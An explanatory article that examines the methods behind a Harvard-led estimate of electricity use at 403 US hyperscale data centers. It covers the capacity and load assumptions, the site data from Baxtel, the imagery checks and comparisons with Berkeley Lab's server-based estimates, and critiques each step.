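# How a Harvard-led study estimated the electricity use of 403 US data centers without facility disclosures

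## What the study measured and why it had to be estimated

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store and process data, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest, called hyperscale data centers, can each draw tens of megawatts. They host cloud computing, the training of large language models and the AI tools that run on those models. In November 2026 a Harvard-led team published an estimate that 403 of these sites in the United States used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, with a central figure of about 82 TWh. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, or what a constant load of about 114 megawatts uses in a year.

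The team estimated each site's electricity use without meter readings by multiplying its power capacity by an assumed level of use. Because the team could not observe the true level, it tried four values, and the range runs from the lowest result to the highest.

*The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026), an account of the project by one of its authors, gives a central figure of about 1.8% of all US electricity, with the four results ranging from 1.5% to 2.2%. Four states account for more than half of the data centers' electricity use. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites, which use about 21 TWh, or roughly a quarter of the total. Oregon follows with 11 TWh, Ohio with 9 and Iowa with 7.

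Most news coverage compared the data centers' electricity use with that of whole states or countries. Edwards (2026), in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, compared the 82 TWh with national totals for 2024 and found that Denmark, Finland, Nigeria and Venezuela each used less. The caption in National Geographic's *Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity as an Entire State* (2026) compares the sites' use to that of Michigan or Tennessee. Those states each use about 100 TWh a year, so the central figure is only about four-fifths of either state's use, and only the top of the range comes close. Many smaller states do use less than 82 TWh.

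The figures were also about 18 months old when they were published. Gianluca Guidi, the lead author, warned in remarks quoted by Edwards that electricity use "could already be substantially larger now in 2026", since companies have kept opening new sites and expanding old ones.

### The team and its three versions

Guidi is a data scientist at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and Francesca Dominici, a Harvard professor, is the corresponding author. Their seven coauthors include researchers at the IMT School in Lucca, Italy, and at the University of California, Los Angeles. One coauthor works at the mapping company Esri, and another at Baxtel, the data center information company that supplied the team's starting list of sites. The authors declare no competing interests.

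Dominici, whose lab is at a school of public health, traces the study to the lab's long-running work on tying air pollution to its sources. In 2023, a *New York Times* investigation of cryptocurrency mining led the group to write a paper on the health effects of the mines' pollution. When the AI boom came, the group asked the same questions about a larger industry: how much electricity the biggest data centers use, and what power plants burn to supply it. The team cared about individual sites because it wanted to trace pollution to its sources, and a national total would not have shown which power plants were involved.

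The estimate went through three public versions. The first, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), is a draft on a Harvard website, in a file dated February 2026. It gave a single figure of 93.66 TWh for the same 403 sites and called the resulting share, 2.10% of US electricity, a minimum. The June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), replaced the single figure with a range of 68–99 TWh and a central figure of about 82 TWh, and dropped the claim that the estimate was a minimum. The final paper, published in *Nature Sustainability* on November 16, 2026, has the same electricity results as the preprint. According to Harvard's press release that day, *Hyperscale data centers’ energy consumption, carbon emissions newly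 estimated by researchers* (Brownstein, 2026), the Chan School and the Harvard Data Science Initiative led the work.

The central figure fell by an eighth between February and June because the team changed its assumption about load while keeping the same set of sites. The June preprint includes the old assumption as one of its four scenarios, with a result of 93.5 TWh.

The February draft compares the sites' electricity use with national consumption in 2022, roughly 4,460 TWh by its figures. The later percentages fit the same total, so the 1.8% is probably data center use in 2024–25 divided by national use from two or three years earlier. The effect of this mismatch on the share is likely small compared with the differences between scenarios.

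### Power, energy and capacity

The method depends on the difference between power and energy. Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, measured in watts or, for large buildings, megawatts (MW, millions of watts). Energy is the total electricity used over a period, measured in units of power multiplied by time, so a site that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. A year's electricity bill is mostly a charge for energy, but data center companies and industry databases tend to advertise power.

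The median facility capacity in the team's sample is 36 MW. Facility capacity is the most power that a site's electrical equipment can deliver, for computers as well as cooling and other overhead. A data center that drew its full 36 MW through all 8,760 hours of a year would use about 315,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.32 TWh.

A data center's average load is below its capacity because engineers size the electrical equipment for the worst cooling conditions, add a safety margin and leave room for more computers later, and because the computing work rises and falls. A year's energy use depends on this average load, which the team expresses as a share of facility capacity called the load coefficient, *u*. At the central value of 0.58, the 36 MW building draws about 21 MW on average and uses about 183,000 megawatt-hours in the year. At the lowest of the four values, 0.48, the same building uses about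 151,000 megawatt-hours, and at the highest, 0.70, about 221,000.

Guidi and colleagues write the calculation for each site as

annual electricity (MWh) = facility capacity (MW) × 8,760 hours × *u*

The 403 sites have a mean capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16,100 MW in total. In the central estimate, they draw an average of 58% of that capacity, or about 9,300 MW. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this gives a national total of just under 82 TWh.

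One figure in the June preprint does not fit its central scenario. The supplement lists the median site's annual use as 209,000 megawatt-hours, but by the same arithmetic, a 36 MW site would use 183,000 at the central scenario's coefficient of 0.58. The listed figure matches the February draft's coefficient of 0.663 and appears to be left over from that draft. The discrepancy does not affect the national totals, but anyone who quotes the "typical" site from that table is using the older, higher assumption.

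Power and energy are easy to confuse, and confusing them produces very large errors. The headline of Downing (2026), *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*, gives the study's result in a unit of power, although the result is an amount of energy. The article's summary correctly gives it as 82 TWh. A steady draw of 82 terawatts for a year would be more than 150 times all the electricity the United States uses in a year.

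### Computers, cooling and the grid

Only part of a data center's electricity, called the IT load, reaches its computers. The rest goes mostly to cooling, with some lost in the equipment that converts and distributes the power. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by its IT load. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead.

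The ratio varies with climate. Guidi and colleagues list average values for the main grid regions in their sample, taken from a 2022 model by Nuoa Lei and Eric Masanet. The averages range from 1.18 in the mild marine climate of the Pacific coast to 1.42 in hot, humid Texas, with 1.32 for the region that includes most of Virginia's sites. At 1.32, the 36 MW building, which draws 21 MW on average, would use about 16 MW for IT equipment and 5 MW for overhead.

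These are averages for climate zones, and the team had no PUE for any individual site. The main calculation does not need one because facility capacity already includes cooling, so multiplying by PUE would count the cooling twice. The team used PUE only in a side calculation to test whether 0.58 is a reasonable load coefficient. The 82 TWh is therefore an estimate of all the electricity the buildings draw. Computation used less than that, by an amount the study did not measure.

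The study uses grid regions in its last stage, to estimate carbon emissions. In each region, a balancing authority matches electricity supply and demand from moment to moment. The largest in the study is PJM, the main balancing authority for Virginia. PJM's territory accounts for about 37.5 of the 82 TWh in the central scenario. Power from many plants mixes on the grid, so nobody can trace it from one plant to one building. The team therefore treats each data center as drawing on all the plants in its region, in proportion to what each plant generates.

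### Which sites count as hyperscale

There is no single agreed cutoff for "hyperscale". The introduction to the February draft describes the sites loosely, by their size and an average capacity of about 40 MW. The June preprint sets out a working definition with three conditions, and a site has to meet all of them:

- A large cloud or internet company operates it, or a colocation company (one that rents out data center space and power) operates it for such customers at scale.
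- Its facility capacity, reported or inferred, is in the tens of megawatts.
- Its building or campus looks like large-scale modular hyperscale construction in aerial images and building-footprint data.

The definition leaves room for judgment, since "tens of megawatts" has no exact lower limit and the third condition depends on someone looking at a picture. The team set no minimum floor area, reasoning that newer sites built for AI can use far more power per square meter than older cloud sites. Many of the sites that passed are fairly small by industry standards. A map legend in the February draft sorts them into four equal groups by capacity, with the lowest group ending at 21 MW and the highest starting at 50 MW.

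The study excludes cryptocurrency mines of any size. Mining uses different hardware and cooling, and Guidi and colleagues cite separate studies of it, including their own. Excluding mines makes the total easier to interpret, because bitcoin mining uses a lot of electricity but has little connection to cloud computing or AI. It also means that the 82 TWh total does not cover every very large computing site in the country.

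### No public list and no public readings

The researchers had to estimate electricity use because outsiders have neither a list of the sites nor their electricity bills to add up. Dominici says that the United States has no public, authoritative list of hyperscale data centers, and that operators rarely publish, or are required to publish, where the sites are or how much power they draw. Companies publish sustainability reports, but the team chose not to rely on them. It built its own inventory from a commercial database and checked the sites against satellite imagery.

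The team got its site records under a data use agreement that bars it from releasing them, because they contain commercially sensitive details about locations and infrastructure. Its code is public, along with totals by state and balancing authority and a synthetic dataset that imitates the real one. Dominici writes that with the code public, "anyone can check our work." That is fair for the method and the arithmetic, but to check a particular site's capacity, an outsider would need similar data from another source or a collaboration, which the team offers in the June preprint.

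The team inferred electricity use and emissions from the information it could observe. It began with the list of sites and found or estimated the capacity of each one. It then assumed an average load to calculate annual electricity use from capacity, and estimated emissions from that use and the mix of power plants in each balancing authority's region.

Errors at one step of this calculation carry into the next. If the database overstates one site's capacity and understates another's, the two errors partly cancel in the national total. An error in the assumed load does not cancel this way, because within each scenario the team applied one coefficient to all 403 sites. If the true average were 10% below 0.58, the central electricity estimate would be about 10% too high, and so would the emissions estimate based on it.

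## Earlier estimates, from server sales to floor space

The best-known estimates of US data center electricity use start from the computers inside the buildings. They come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a California research center that works for the US Department of Energy. A 2007 report to Congress estimated that the country's data centers used about 61 TWh in 2006. Berkeley Lab published national reports in 2016 and 2024, and an update in June 2026.

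### Counting servers

A server is a computer that does a data center's work, such as running a website or a language model. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) began with server sales. The International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm, tracks how many servers manufacturers ship to the United States each year. Shipments stayed around 3 million a year until 2016 and passed 6.5 million in 2022.

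The researchers worked out how many servers were running in a given year by adding up shipments from the preceding years, going back as far as the average server lasts. They put that lifetime at 4.4 years until 2019, rising to 5.7 years by 2023. The total, called the installed base, grew from 14 million servers in 2014 to 21 million in 2020.

They then estimated the power each server draws. Servers almost never reach the maximum on their specification sheets, so the team used a weighted average:

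average power = (working power × share of time working) + (idle power × share of time idle)

The shares are assumptions that vary with the type of server and data center. The researchers multiplied the installed base by average power and by 8,760 hours to get the servers' electricity use for the year, which was nearly 100 TWh in 2023. They added storage drives and network switches, then multiplied by PUE to cover cooling and other overhead. They got their PUE values by simulating cooling systems with weather data from 965 stations, and the national average was about 1.4. The total for 2023 was 176 TWh, or 4.4% of US electricity.

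According to the same model, data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and 76 TWh in 2018. Much of the growth after that came from servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. These servers used under 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. The latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimated 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. It also lowered the figures for earlier years slightly, mainly because IDC had cut its count of GPU shipments.

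An advantage of counting servers is that companies have already bought them, whereas forecasts based on requests to utilities can include data centers that are never built. But estimates based on server counts still depend heavily on their inputs. The 2016 report estimated that data centers used 70 TWh in 2014, while in 2024 the same kind of model gave about 60 TWh for 2014. Shehabi and colleagues attribute the drop to several changes, including lower shipment figures, a lower PUE and more realistic wattages for the largest servers. The 2016 report also projected flat electricity use through 2020 because its scenarios did not include the rise of AI.

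The method cannot establish how much electricity a particular site uses, because the sales data do not show which building each server ends up in. The researchers divided the national stock among types of data center, using IDC's estimates of how many racks each type holds, so any figure for a single building would be a share of the national total. They also compiled a list of more than 3,000 data centers with locations, which they used to match the stock to local weather and power supplies, and to rank Virginia first for data center electricity, ahead of California and Texas.

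For some AI chips, the sales data don't even show which country the chips are in. Google and a few other companies design their own chips, and IDC uses its worldwide shipment total for these chips as its US figure. Smith and colleagues note that Google rents out time on such chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands, but they found no data on how many are abroad.

The 2024 report also does not settle how much electricity hyperscale sites use. In their text, Shehabi and colleagues group them with colocation sites. Together the two types held 74% of servers in 2023 and accounted for almost 80% of the servers' electricity. Separating them would mean relying on the model's assumption that GPU servers are split evenly between hyperscale sites and large colocation sites. The Harvard team also defines hyperscale differently, including some colocation sites.

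### Estimating from floor space

Md Abu Bakar Siddik, Arman Shehabi and Landon Marston took a more geographic approach in *The environmental footprint of data centers in the United States* (2021). Siddik and Shehabi later worked on the 2024 Berkeley Lab report. According to Guidi and colleagues, the 2021 study used data center records from private providers and estimated electricity use from floor space. For hyperscale sites in 2018, it estimated 22.85 TWh of electricity use and 10.5 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions.

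Floor space is an appealing basis for estimates because anyone can measure a roof from an aerial photograph, even when the operator keeps its electricity bills private. But similar buildings can hold very different amounts of equipment. In the June preprint's sample, the middle half of sites range from 1.1 to 2.1 kilowatts of capacity per square meter, so two ordinary hyperscale buildings of the same size can differ in capacity by a factor of nearly two.

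In a more extreme case, hyperscale sites in Virginia and Wyoming both average about 18,000 square meters, but their estimated electricity use per site is 0.15 TWh in Virginia and 0.61 TWh in Wyoming. Wyoming has only two sites in the sample, so its average is weak evidence about the industry, but it shows how inaccurate a floor-space estimate could be for one building. Over hundreds of buildings, many such errors would cancel out if the assumed electricity use per square meter is right on average. That average can become outdated as companies put more powerful chips into the same space.

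### From bitcoin mines to 2,132 data centers

The Harvard group studied bitcoin mines before it studied data centers. Its paper on the mines, *The environmental burden of the United States' bitcoin mining boom*, circulated as a preprint in 2024 and appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

The Harvard-led team's first data center estimate was much broader than the one that made the news in 2026. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, November 2024) covered 2,132 data centers of all kinds, an estimated 78% of the US total, from September 2023 to August 2024. Their capacities ranged from 0.04 MW, about enough for a closet of servers, to 325 MW.

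The team was already using most of its later method. It bought a list of sites from Baxtel, added details from other websites and checked building sizes against OpenStreetMap, a free online map. Baxtel supplied a power capacity for 1,795 sites. For the other 337, the team estimated capacity with a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees. Floor area was by far the most useful input, so the floor-space problem partly remained. In the team's test, the model accounted for about 77% of the variation in capacity between sites.

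Guidi and colleagues then multiplied each site's capacity by 8,760 hours and by 0.75. They called the 0.75 "uptime", but it serves the same purpose as the load coefficient in the later versions. They applied it to every site regardless of size. They listed this as a limitation and said that the industry closely guards the figures needed to do better.

The result was 192.64 TWh of electricity and 105.59 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. A side calculation that counted only the power plants likely to respond to extra demand, instead of every plant in a site's region, gave a similar emissions total of 101 million tons.

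The electricity figure is very close to Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for 2024, which came from an independent method, but some of the agreement is probably luck. The preprint left out about a fifth of the country's data centers, which lowers its total, but it also used a load coefficient of 0.75, which raises the total and is higher than any of the four values the team now uses. At the current central value of 0.58, the same 2,132 sites would come to about 149 TWh.

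The later study covers less than a fifth as many sites but more than half the capacity, about 16,100 MW compared with about 29,300 MW in 2024. The median site capacity rose from 4.5 MW to 36 MW. The estimate fell from 193 to 82 TWh, mostly because the list was narrower. At the old load coefficient of 0.75, the 403 sites would have used about 106 TWh, so dropping the other sites removed roughly 87 TWh and lowering the coefficient removed the remaining 24 TWh.

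The change in scope affected some states much more than others. Dividing each state's electricity use by the number of hours covered and the load coefficient gives its data center capacity. Oregon's capacity is about 2,300 MW in the 2024 preprint and 2,200 MW in the June preprint, so nearly all of it seems to be hyperscale. Virginia's falls from about 7,900 to 4,100 MW, and Texas's from 2,900 to 900 MW. These comparisons are rough because the two lists cover different periods. Still, the 2026 figures are a poor guide to the load on the Texas grid, since they leave out most of the data center capacity that the same group counted there two years earlier.

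In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues give two reasons for studying hyperscale sites. The first is that these sites are easy to see and have well-documented designs, which allows more robust statistics. The second is that they account for a growing share of the industry's electricity. The first reason makes practical sense, because large standardized buildings are easier to recognize from above than a server room inside an office block. The second relies on the Berkeley Lab figures that combine hyperscale with colocation. Neither reason quite explains why the team dropped the other sites, and the June preprint does not list the 2024 preprint among its references.

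### How much has changed since 2018?

Guidi and colleagues' central estimate is 3.6 times the 22.85 TWh that the 2021 study gave for hyperscale sites in 2018. They describe their full range as a three- to four-fold increase and say this is consistent with hyperscale sites continuing to replace smaller, less efficient data centers.

Some of that increase is certainly real, but the two figures come from different methods and different lists of sites.

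| Estimate | Period | Data centers covered | Starting point | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siddik, Shehabi and Marston | 2018 | Hyperscale | Floor space | 22.85 |
| Shehabi and colleagues | 2018 | All | Server sales | 76 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | All | Server sales | 192 |
| Guidi and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Sept 2023–Aug 2024 | 2,132 of all kinds | Capacity × 0.75 | 192.64 |
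| Guidi and colleagues, June preprint | May 2024–Apr 2025 | 403 hyperscale | Capacity × 0.48 to 0.70 | 68–99 |

The Berkeley Lab figures are the best guide to real growth, because the lab used nearly the same method for both years. They show that electricity use by all data centers rose by a factor of about 2.5 between 2018 and 2024. Use at hyperscale sites probably grew faster. The share of servers in hyperscale and colocation sites rose from 57% in 2020 to 74% in 2023, and the big AI installations went into these two types of site. A three- or fourfold increase is therefore plausible, but comparing the 2021 and 2026 studies does not measure it.

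The estimated increase since 2018 varies considerably with the load assumption. For the same 403 buildings, it is 3.0 times at a coefficient of 0.48 and 4.3 times at 0.70. The team started with 675 hyperscale sites but could use only 403, so a complete count would give a higher total for 2024–25 and a larger increase.

The 2018 figure is also uncertain. It equals about 30% of Berkeley Lab's national total for that year, but estimates of the hyperscale share from that period have since changed. The lab's 2016 report projected that hyperscale sites would hold 40% of servers by 2020, while its 2024 report put the share for that year at 25%. Hyperscale servers tend to be more heavily used, so their share of electricity differs from their share of servers. But if the 2021 study overestimated the hyperscale share of the industry, its 2018 starting figure is too high and the true growth was larger.

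Emissions are harder to compare than electricity use because they also depend on how each study assigns power plants to data centers. The June preprint's central figure of about 45 million tons is more than four times the 2021 study's 10.5 million tons for 2018. The increase is bigger than for electricity because the 2021 study's totals work out to about 460 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 545 in the June preprint.

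The 2024 preprint had the same problem. Guidi and colleagues compared their 105.59 million tons with the 31.5 million tons that the 2021 study gave for all data centers in 2018, and called the difference a three-fold increase. The comparison reached a wide audience. *AI's emissions are about to skyrocket even further*, a news story about the preprint, said simply that data center emissions had tripled since 2018. A month after the preprint, Shehabi and colleagues put the industry's 2023 emissions at 61 million tons, slightly less than double the 2018 figure.

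## How the team found and checked 403 sites

For the 2026 estimate, the team started with 675 records from Baxtel, which had also supplied the team's 2024 list. Each record had the operator's name, an address, and a latitude and longitude. Baxtel also had a power capacity for 397 of the sites and a floor area for 392. The team checked the records against maps and aerial photographs and kept 403 of them.

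News accounts differ on where the list came from. Edwards, relying on Harvard's press release, wrote that the researchers identified the sites "using satellite imagery". National Geographic mentioned a commercial database as well as imagery, which is closer to the method in the June preprint. The team looked up addresses it already had and did not search imagery of the country for unlisted data centers, so a site that Baxtel had missed could not enter the study.

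### From an address to a building

Guidi and colleagues first turned each address into a point on the map. Ordinary mapping software often puts that point on the street in front of a building, so they used a method that puts it on the roof or in the middle of the property.

The team then laid the points over OpenStreetMap's outlines of more than 64 million US buildings. When a point fell inside an outline, they took that outline as the data center and calculated its area. If Baxtel listed a floor area, they used that instead because they considered it more accurate and up to date.

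Finally, they looked at each point and its surroundings in Esri World Imagery, a mosaic of satellite and aerial photographs, to judge whether the point sat in a building that "could reasonably be" a hyperscale data center. They looked for large buildings with uniform outlines, visible electrical equipment, and several buildings of similar size close together, since hyperscale companies often put several copies of a standard design on one campus.

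This step depended on human judgment, and Guidi and colleagues do not report how many people reviewed the images, how often they disagreed or how many buildings they rejected. Warehouses can also be large, uniform and built next to others just like them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, says in its *Methodology* that outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from warehouses and factories. The Harvard team's published criteria include electrical equipment but not cooling. The reviewers probably mistook few warehouses for data centers, though, because Baxtel had already listed the addresses they checked as data centers.

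The imagery was less useful for determining whether a data center is *hyperscale*. The team counts a building run by a colocation company as hyperscale only if the company serves large cloud or internet firms at scale. The imagery doesn't show a building's tenants, and Baxtel says it does not track them. The preprint describes no separate check on tenants, so the team seems to have relied largely on Baxtel's hyperscale labels for colocation sites.

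Directories also differ on what counts as one site. Data Center Map, a competing directory, explains in *About our Data* that it has separate listings for campuses, buildings with several operators, and "facilities", which can be whole buildings or single rooms. The Harvard team's definition of a site allows for either a building or a campus, so its count of 403 is hard to compare with counts from other directories. How sites are divided doesn't affect the electricity total, as long as the list includes each megawatt only once.

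### Why 272 sites dropped out

Guidi and colleagues suggest several reasons why they could not locate and measure every site on Baxtel's list:

- The rooftop method needs a database of building or property points, which does not cover the whole country evenly and can be out of date.
- The aerial photographs can be out of date too.
- Some addresses lead to a different building on the same campus, such as an office.
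- Companies build data centers so quickly that some had not yet appeared on maps or in photographs.

The team calls these potential reasons and does not say how many sites each one accounts for. The last one may matter more than its place on the list suggests, because the team used OpenStreetMap building outlines from March 29, 2024, about a month before the study period began. The team could not match a building that volunteers had not drawn by then, even if it ran for most of the following year. New buildings were therefore more likely to drop out than old ones, unless Baxtel had already supplied their details.

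According to the preprint, Baxtel had capacities for 397 of the original 675 sites, and 397 of the final 403 sites have a reported capacity. If both counts are right, all 272 sites the team dropped lacked a reported capacity.

That would make practical sense, because the team needs a site's floor area only to estimate its capacity when the capacity is unknown, and a site with neither figure is of little use. But it would also mean that the imagery review did not reject any site for which Baxtel had a capacity. Baxtel's addresses may have been that accurate, or the team may have counted the 397 after removing other sites, in which case the figure would not reflect the ones it dropped.

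If the first reading is correct, the sample consists almost entirely of the hyperscale sites that Baxtel knew most about. These sites could easily differ from other hyperscale sites in age, size or operator. For example, companies that keep their capacity private would be underrepresented.

Some of the 272 dropped sites may not have been operating data centers. Baxtel says it follows projects from announcement through construction to operation, and Guidi and colleagues do not say how many of the 675 were running by April 2025. The study's total is too low if any of the dropped sites were running, but those that were not running did not belong in it.

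The list has since grown. *The hidden water geography of U.S. hyperscale data centers*, a study of water use by Guidi and Dominici, covers 472 sites for the year ending in March 2026. Its electricity figures imply a combined capacity of about 20,000 MW, compared with about 16,100 MW for the 403 sites. Some of the additional sites could be new, and others could be older sites whose capacity Baxtel learned later.

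### What a photograph can confirm

An aerial photograph can confirm that a plausible building stands at a given address. Together with a map outline, it also gives the area of the building's footprint. A two-story data center has about twice as much floor area as its footprint, and the preprint does not mention correcting for extra floors.

The team did not use the photographs to measure power, although other researchers have tried to. Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Its researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and apply a formula based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity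 stated in a permit.

Most estimates are less precise than that. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of a site's IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors are larger when researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook the cooling units for another type and came up with 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

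Epoch AI says that images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less help in counting cooling fans. Guidi and colleagues give the resolution of their imagery as 3 centimeters, so by that figure it was more than sharp enough. But counting fans would not have worked for every site, because Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside and Epoch AI's formula does not cover them. Amazon is one of the largest hyperscale operators, so this could be a substantial gap. Counting fans at hundreds of sites would also take a lot of work.

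The team could have done this for just a few dozen of the 403 sites, though. An estimate that could be 40% off is too imprecise to rely on for one building's capacity. But because these estimates are independent of Baxtel, together they could have shown whether Baxtel's numbers tend to be much too high or too low.

### Where the capacity figures came from

The team took the power capacity of 397 of the 403 sites from Baxtel. According to Guidi and colleagues, Baxtel gathers its information from news outlets and other media, satellite imagery, direct contact with data center companies, and audits from large interconnection providers, which link networks inside data centers. Baxtel says it checks each site individually using public filings, "provider input" and its own research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes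 Baxtel as one of several aggregators that draw on permits and news articles.

Many of these sources get their information from the operators. A news story about a 60 MW data center usually relies on the company's announcement, and the company or its contractors fill in the permit applications. The team made its estimate without disclosures from operators in the sense that it had no meter data, but it did have information from Baxtel that operators had released in some form.

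This is partly an advantage, because operators know how much equipment they have installed. But companies announce capacities to attract customers and investors, and permits often describe plans that can change. Baxtel records current and planned capacity separately, though, and the team used the "current_mw" field, so the figures should leave out later phases.

Dominici calls the list "our own inventory" and writes that the team "went looking from above". That is partly fair, because the team mapped, measured and reviewed the 403 sites itself. But Baxtel supplied the names, the addresses and almost all the capacities. The capacities matter most for the electricity estimate, and the total would have been the same if the team had used the same 403 records without the imagery review.

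Eric Bell is the coauthor who works at Baxtel. The June preprint credits three other authors with collecting and preparing the data, and Bell only with reviewing and editing the text, which every author did. Having a coauthor from the data supplier can help, because someone on the team knows how the company compiled the records. But Baxtel sells licenses to its data and displays Harvard's name on the page that advertises them, so it benefits when people trust its numbers. That is a good reason to want a check from a source with no stake in the numbers, though it doesn't suggest they are wrong.

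### The six missing capacities

For six sites, the team knew the floor area but not the capacity, so it estimated the capacity with a gradient-boosted regression tree model. A regression tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a building is larger than a certain size. Boosting means fitting a small tree, fitting another to the errors that remain, and repeating this many times. The final prediction is the sum of all the trees' results.

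The model's inputs were floor area, climate type and balancing authority. It included floor area because bigger buildings usually have more capacity. Climate affects how much cooling a building needs, and the balancing authority stands in for other regional differences.

The team tested the model by hiding some sites with known capacities, fitting the model to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden values. It scored the results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average every time. The scores depended heavily on which sites the team hid:

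| Sites hidden for the test | R² | Average error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| One random 15% | 0.807 | 8.1 |
| Repeated random 15% | 0.491 | 10.4 |
| Whole states | 0.609 | 11.8 |
| Whole balancing authorities | 0.667 | 12.3 |
| Whole climate categories | 0.279 | 13.5 |

The R² of 0.807 comes from a single random selection of about 60 sites. It was high by chance, since R² averaged only 0.491 when the team repeated the test with other random selections. Guidi and colleagues present the 0.807 as an illustration, not as proof that the model works well. They consider the climate test, with an R² of 0.279, the best guide to how the model would perform in unfamiliar places.

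The model got a higher R² when the team hid whole states or balancing authorities than when it hid random sites, which is odd because predicting for an unfamiliar region should be harder. Guidi and colleagues attribute this partly to sites within one balancing authority having similar capacities. But R² compares the model's errors with the spread of the true values, so a smaller spread should lower the score unless the errors shrink too. A more likely explanation is that R² is based on squared errors, so a few very large sites can change it a lot. The average error is less sensitive to such sites, and it rises, as expected, from 10.4 MW in the repeated random tests to about 12 MW for unfamiliar regions and 13.5 MW for unfamiliar climates.

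The model's average error of 10 MW or more is large compared with the median site capacity of 36 MW, but it has little effect on the 2026 estimate because the team modeled only six sites. Without those sites, the central estimate falls from 81.8 to 81.0 TWh, or by about 1%. If the model had given all six twice their true capacity, the national total would be only about half a percent too high. The error would be a serious problem if the team had relied on the model for many sites, as it did in 2024, when Guidi and colleagues used a similar model to fill in 337 capacities.

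### What if the other 397 are wrong?

The tests of the model don't measure the accuracy of Baxtel's capacities, because the team used those capacities as the correct answers. The effect of errors in the capacities depends on whether the errors are independent or tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose the capacity figure for each site is typically off by 30%, too high at some sites and too low at others. Most of these errors would cancel out over 403 sites, leaving the national total off by only about 2%. The errors would cancel less in states with few sites. Nebraska has eight sites in the sample, so its total would typically be off by about 11%, and Wyoming's, with two, by about 21%.

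Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. If Baxtel's capacities were 10% too high on average, the central estimate would be about 7 TWh too high, no matter how many sites were on the list.

The most obvious way this could happen is if some of Baxtel's figures measure a different kind of capacity than the team assumed. The team treats every figure from Baxtel as facility capacity, which includes cooling and other overhead. Guidi and colleagues say this matches how industry datasets commonly report capacity. But some companies quote only the power available to the computers, and Baxtel uses the term "power capacity" in its public description of its data without saying which it means.

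Epoch AI estimates a whole facility's power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for hyperscale companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. If half of the capacity in the Harvard team's list were really IT capacity, the central estimate should be about 90 to 98 TWh instead of 82. There is no evidence that this happened, but the preprint includes no site-by-site check that would rule it out.

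Timing could cause an error in the other direction. The formula covers all 8,760 hours of the year, so a building that opened or added half its capacity in the fall of 2024 would count as if its full capacity had been available since May. The old map outlines limit this problem for new buildings, but not for buildings already on the map that expanded during the year.

The Harvard team's preprint reports no comparison with a second source for any of its sites, though one would help with most of these questions. 451 Research, a competitor of Baxtel, has a database of more than 13,000 data centers worldwide, including hyperscale sites, with over 100 pieces of information on each. Researchers can access it through Princeton University. Permits for backup generators could also help, because operators often install enough generators to cover a site's peak load. Epoch AI used several kinds of evidence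 for OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. Its estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

### The power-density check

The team made one broad check on the capacities. It divided each site's capacity by its floor area and compared the average power density, about 1,600 watts per square meter, with industry figures. In a report, Goldman Sachs put the figure for data centers at about 1,740 and predicted that it would reach about 1,900 by 2027. Guidi and colleagues also say that their average falls within the ranges in an industry survey and in academic work on data center cooling.

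This check would catch a very large error, such as capacities in the wrong unit or ten times too high. It is much less likely to catch errors of 20% or 40%, because even the middle half of sites range from about 1,100 to 2,100 watts per square meter. If every capacity were really IT capacity, correcting the mistake would raise the average to between 1,900 and 2,200, which would still look reasonable for new data centers.

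The group's earlier work also shows that this check is hard to fail, because the group has treated both a low result and a close match as favorable. In 2024, Guidi and colleagues calculated an average of about 92 watts per square foot (roughly 990 per square meter) for data centers of all kinds and compared it with a figure of 150 watts per square foot. They took the gap as a sign that their results were conservative and gave a lower bound on electricity use. The hyperscale average in the June preprint is 151 watts per square foot, and the group takes its closeness to industry figures as a sign that the capacities are plausible.

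Before calculating the average density, the team removed sites whose density was more than two standard deviations from the mean. This is a common way to keep a few extreme values from distorting an average. But an extreme density can be a sign that the capacity or floor area is wrong, so this step also removes some of the records that most need checking. The electricity total still includes all 403 sites.

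The preprint's state figures imply that Wyoming's two sites average about 120 MW of capacity, or about 6,700 watts per square meter, roughly four times the national average. The sites may be very dense data centers, or the capacity may cover a whole campus while the floor area covers only the building at the address point. In the second case, the capacity and the electricity estimate based on it could still be right.

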